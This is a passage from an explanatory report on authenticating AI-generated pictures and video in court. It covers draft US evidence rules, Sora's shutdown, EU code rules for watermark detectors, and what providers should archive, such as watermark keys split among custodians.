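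A suitable finding is: "This picture is probably derived from P or a close relative of P. P carries A's watermark. The picture's texture is consistent with B's family, which suggests B was the last tool. We could not determine which account made P or whether it began as a photograph." The examiner should attach the assumed rates, because the calculation ignores siblings of P and the possibility that the mark was forged.

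### What US federal courts require

The US federal rules of evidence have no special rule for AI fakes, so the general rules apply. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 covers an AI tool if a testifying expert uses it to reach a conclusion. The expert must then show that the tool is reliable. To authenticate a picture under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the picture is what the party says it is.

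The rules are less clear when nobody testifies as an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. A reporter who showed the court a "Watermark detected" screen could raise the same problem.

The committee that Furman chairs has drafted a new Rule 707 to fill this gap. It would apply most of Rule 702's requirements to AI output offered without an expert, and would ordinarily still require an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note tells judges to consider:

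- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
- what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result
- whether independent evaluators have tested it and the other side has access to it
- whether the other side knows enough about how and why it works

Google's public detector would probably do badly on several of these points, because its documents give no error rates and its terms ban automated bulk testing. A preserved detector with a documented threshold and reference set would be easier to defend.

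A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with disputed pictures, recordings and text. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. In the worked example of a negative result, the probability of "not AI" rose from 50% to 55.5%. That is just over the 50% threshold, but only because the examiner assumed 50% at the start. A court should ask where the starting probability came from before it relies on the final one.

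Neither draft is in force. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee's parent body decided in June 2026 not to act on Rule 707 yet. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

One reason for the delay is that judges have seen few such disputes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey would have missed any fakes that nobody challenged. In a Texas case, fabricated audiovisual material from an informant led to an indictment, although nobody has established that AI made it.

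Brinsa also writes that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, proposed listing facts in the note to Rule 901(c) that could support an initial claim of fabrication, including odd or missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file, and gaps in the record of who held it. An examiner can document all of these without the generator, even when the watermark and trace tests are inconclusive.

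## What to preserve before a generator is shut down

Several tests need something only the provider has, such as a watermark key or a record of past output. If nobody saves these before the service closes, examiners cannot recreate them later. OpenAI announced Sora's closure in advance, yet it is still unclear what evidence remains.

### What happened to Sora

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it promised the visible watermark, C2PA metadata and internal search tools described earlier. In the user tests that disputed the metadata claim, C2PA's tools found no manifest in videos with the visible mark, but found one in a video that a subscriber to the most expensive plan had downloaded without the mark. One person's tests can't show what every download route did. If they are representative, each file had only one of the two signals, and cropping out the visible mark would leave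 neither, as in the reporter's clip.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) mentions neither a hidden watermark in Sora's pixels nor the search tools.

Sora closed in stages. A notice on OpenAI's forum, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, warned American users of the first version to download their images and videos before OpenAI removed them. The Sora app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies build Sora into their own products. A clip made in the summer of 2026 can therefore be from Sora, and the company that generated it through the API may still have the prompt and the original file.

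The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* reported that OpenAI had not decided whether to offer a final chance to export data. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has carried out its planned deletion of users' data.

In October, The Information reported a plan to revive Sora. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, says OpenAI was in talks with an unnamed start-up that develops AI video for film-makers. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former leader, Bill Peebles. The start-up would adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it, and OpenAI would receive shares. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the weights.

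Even if the deal goes through, an adapted model's output may be a poor substitute for archived Sora videos.

| Evidence | What is known | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Manifests in the files | Public software can still read them | How many Sora files ever had one |
| Model weights | OpenAI planned to continue Sora as a research project | Whether anyone kept the exact versions that users had |
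| Users' prompts, uploads and videos | OpenAI plans to delete its copies | Whether it has done so, and how much users exported |
| Search tools and their index | OpenAI had them at launch | Whether they still exist, and whether the deletion covers them |

The index may be the greatest loss, because OpenAI has described no hidden watermark for Sora. Once a file has lost its manifest and visible mark, the index is the only known provider tool that could link it to the service. OpenAI's public checker supports images, audio and PDFs, but not video.

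OpenAI also excludes some models, including sora-2, from its newer provenance signals because it plans to retire them soon. A generator's last outputs may therefore have weaker marks than outputs from the models that replace it.

### What the EU code requires when a detector closes

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out one way to comply. The rules take effect in three steps:

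| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The marking duty for new AI systems, and the duty to label deepfakes and some published text |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 February 2027 | The code's deadline for making watermark detectors work together |

The Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* confirms the first two dates, and the code itself gives the third. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) reported the August change on the day. The Commission's page doesn't make clear who benefits from the extension to December, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that it covers only the marking duty, so the labelling duty began in August for everyone. Sora was already on the market in August and was due to close completely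 in September, so the marking duty probably never applied to it.

Sub-measure 2.1.4 of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires a company that replaces its detector to make sure the new one works at least as well and can read the old marks. A company that stops without a replacement must give its detector to the market surveillance authorities so that they can check older content where necessary.

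This is a useful rule, but it has several gaps:

- It applies to detectors that a company developed itself. A company that uses Google's SynthID may have no detector to hand over.
- It doesn't list what must come with the detector. The key is presumably included, since the detector won't work without it, but the authorities will also need the threshold and the documentation. For a watermark in the starting noise, they need a model for inversion too.
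- It sets no deadline. A bankrupt company may have no staff left to hand anything over.
- It doesn't oblige the authorities to test a file for a reporter or a defendant.

OpenAI endorsed the code in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), the day after the code came out, and has since signed it. This is unlikely to help preserve Sora's index, because the retirement rule applies to detectors that a company stops providing, and OpenAI used the Sora search tools only internally.

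The code also leaves the examiner with few logs. Its first draft required logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields, but the final version makes it optional. Companies that keep logs must limit them to output and let users control what the logs store and for how long. Such a log would lack the prompt and any photograph the user uploaded as the starting image.

The code also leaves forensic detection optional, because the drafters considered it too immature to meet the Act's requirements. The code encourages companies to contribute to reference datasets for testing detectors, but it doesn't require anyone to preserve the outputs that trace tests need.

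The code requires companies to sign and time-stamp metadata where the system has access to the time, but it doesn't require the timestamp to come from an independent authority. A company could arguably comply by using its own clock, and its signatures would then fail once the certificate expired.

The February 2027 deadline could make it easier to find the right detector, but how much this helps after a company closes would depend on the solution it chose. A publicly readable signpost in the file would still show which detector to look for, and a detector shared by several companies could continue without one of them. If the company had instead adopted a standard way for others to query its own detector, that detector would stop working when the company closed.

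### Detection reports that outlast the detector

Under the code, anyone who checks a file can ask to download the result in a digitally signed form. The report must include at least a hash of the file, an address or other identifier for the detector, and the time:

report = (H(file), result, detector, time)

signature = Sign(private key, report)

If the detector closes before a trial in 2030, an examiner can hash the file again, compare the result with the hash in the report, and check the signature with the public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, they show what the detector found in that exact file, so the examiner has to keep the original upload along with the report.

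The code doesn't require the report to include the score, the threshold or the detector's version. Without error rates for that version, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. An examiner should therefore save the documentation at the same time, and also the certificate needed to check the signature. A trusted timestamp on the report would also help after the certificate expires.

The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, shows a less durable record. Its sample result gives the time of the check and lists the signals the tool found, but has no hash or signature, so anyone could type one. An examiner who receives such a result can hash it together with the file and have a time-stamping authority sign the hash. This proves that the record existed by a certain date, but not that it came from OpenAI.

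### What the code leaves uncovered

Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with Article 50(2), but the article has no rule for what should happen to a detector when its owner closes. Even signatories don't have to watermark texts shorter than 200 tokens.

Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, are harder to cover. The code encourages their developers to build the watermark into the model, but a user who controls the software may be able to leave it out. Protecting a signing key is also difficult when every user has a copy of the program, and the code makes an exception for this. A developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence only has to advise users not to remove metadata, while other companies must prohibit its removal in their terms.

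On the other hand, open models are the easiest to preserve, since thousands of people may have the weights.

California's AI Transparency Act is binding but narrower. It applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. From 2 August 2026, under a 2025 amendment, these companies must provide a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must include the company, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. The EU code leaves most of these details optional.

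From 2027, the Californian act will also forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets recognised standards, while the EU code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. But the act doesn't cover text. It also has no equivalent of the EU rule on handing over a detector, so if a company closes, its identifiers may remain in millions of files with nobody able to read them.

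### What to save first

The table lists what to save, in order of value. It assumes the provider used a hidden watermark. For Sora, the output hashes would come first. The storage figures are rough estimates based on typical file sizes.

| What to keep | Test it keeps possible | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, keys, threshold and reference scores | Watermark or trait | Little storage, but regular maintenance | People with the key may be able to forge marks |
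| Manifests, certificates and trust lists | Signed metadata | 20 terabytes for a billion manifests of 20 kilobytes | Captions and thumbnails can expose users |
| Output hashes and the program that computes them | Search of the provider's output | 80 gigabytes for a billion ten-second clips | Account numbers would reveal who made a file |
| Sample of outputs with prompts and settings | Attribution from model traces | 100 gigabytes for 20,000 clips | People could study the marks in order to copy or remove them |
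| Autoencoder or full weights | Autoencoder test, noise comparison and inversion | 20 gigabytes for ten billion weights, plus hardware to run them | People could run the generator without its safeguards |

The detector and its settings come first because the detector can be used to identify where a sample came from in one test with a known error rate. For example, OpenAI now marks ChatGPT's text in the EU with textGrain. At each step, the software makes several adjusted sets of token probabilities, which average out to the original ones, and a key selects the set to use. A detector needs the same key and matching settings to read the mark. OpenAI can also make the mark stronger in languages where it is hard to detect. At a 1% false positive rate and the normal strength, the detector recognised 69.0% of Spanish samples but only 42.2% of Romanian ones, so an examiner needs separate detection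 rates for each language.

Journalists and researchers can help by testing the detector on a large set of known files before it closes. The EU code gives them free access without limits on volume. OpenAI currently asks organisations to apply for higher limits on its checks of images, audio and PDFs, and does not guarantee approval.

The watermark key needs more protection than the rest of the archive. With many watermarks, anyone who has the key can add the mark as well as read it, so a leak casts doubt on every marked file that first appears afterwards. But if only one organisation has the key, that organisation may lose it.

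Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, reduces both risks. To divide a key K among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it, the provider picks two random numbers, a and b, and a prime number p larger than K. Custodian number x receives

f(x) = K + a · x + b · x² (mod p)

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Three shares determine the curve and therefore K, but two reveal nothing about K. Suppose each custodian has an independent 10% chance of losing what it holds over twenty years, and a 10% chance of leaking it:

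| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 10% |
| Five custodians with a full copy each | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five custodians with a share each | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The custodians could be universities, archives and a market surveillance authority. They would need to rebuild the key on a secure machine for each round of tests and delete it afterwards, because leaving a complete copy there would defeat the purpose of splitting the key.

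The provider should destroy the private key that signed its manifests at shutdown. Nobody needs the key to validate old files, and anyone who obtained it could sign new false statements. Before the signing certificate expires, the provider should get trusted timestamps for any stored manifests without one. It should also save the issuer's latest responses on whether the certificate has been revoked.

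The provider can reduce the privacy risk of output hashes by deleting the account numbers. An examiner can still learn that a file came from the generator, but not who made it. People could still use the list of hashes to check whether a private picture they had was AI-made, so access should be limited. The provider can also hash the complete list and have an independent authority timestamp that hash. If somebody later added a picture to the list to make it look like the generator's work, the list's hash would no longer match the timestamped one.

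The sample of outputs doesn't need user data, because staff can write the prompts. If a generator has had four versions and five common settings, saving 1,000 clips for each combination gives 20,000 in total. A sample of 1,000 is enough to measure the accuracy of a test that is right 90% of the time to within about two percentage points. The archive should include the original exports and copies downloaded from the main social media platforms, since nobody can later reproduce how a platform compressed files in 2026.

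The latents are also worth saving. The latent for a 512 × 512 image from an early Stable Diffusion model takes up only 33 kilobytes at two bytes per value. For models that use a codebook, saving the vectors behind each picture would let researchers train the backwards decoder after the shutdown.

Outsiders can build a similar archive while a service is open, though without the latents. For Sora, they now have to rely on clips that people have already saved.

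The weights come last because they are the riskiest item to share and the one a company is least likely to release. But if the watermark is in the starting noise, the detector needs the weights for inversion, so they belong at the top of the list with the key. In other cases, the autoencoder may be enough. It is usually much smaller than the full model and can't generate pictures from a prompt by itself.
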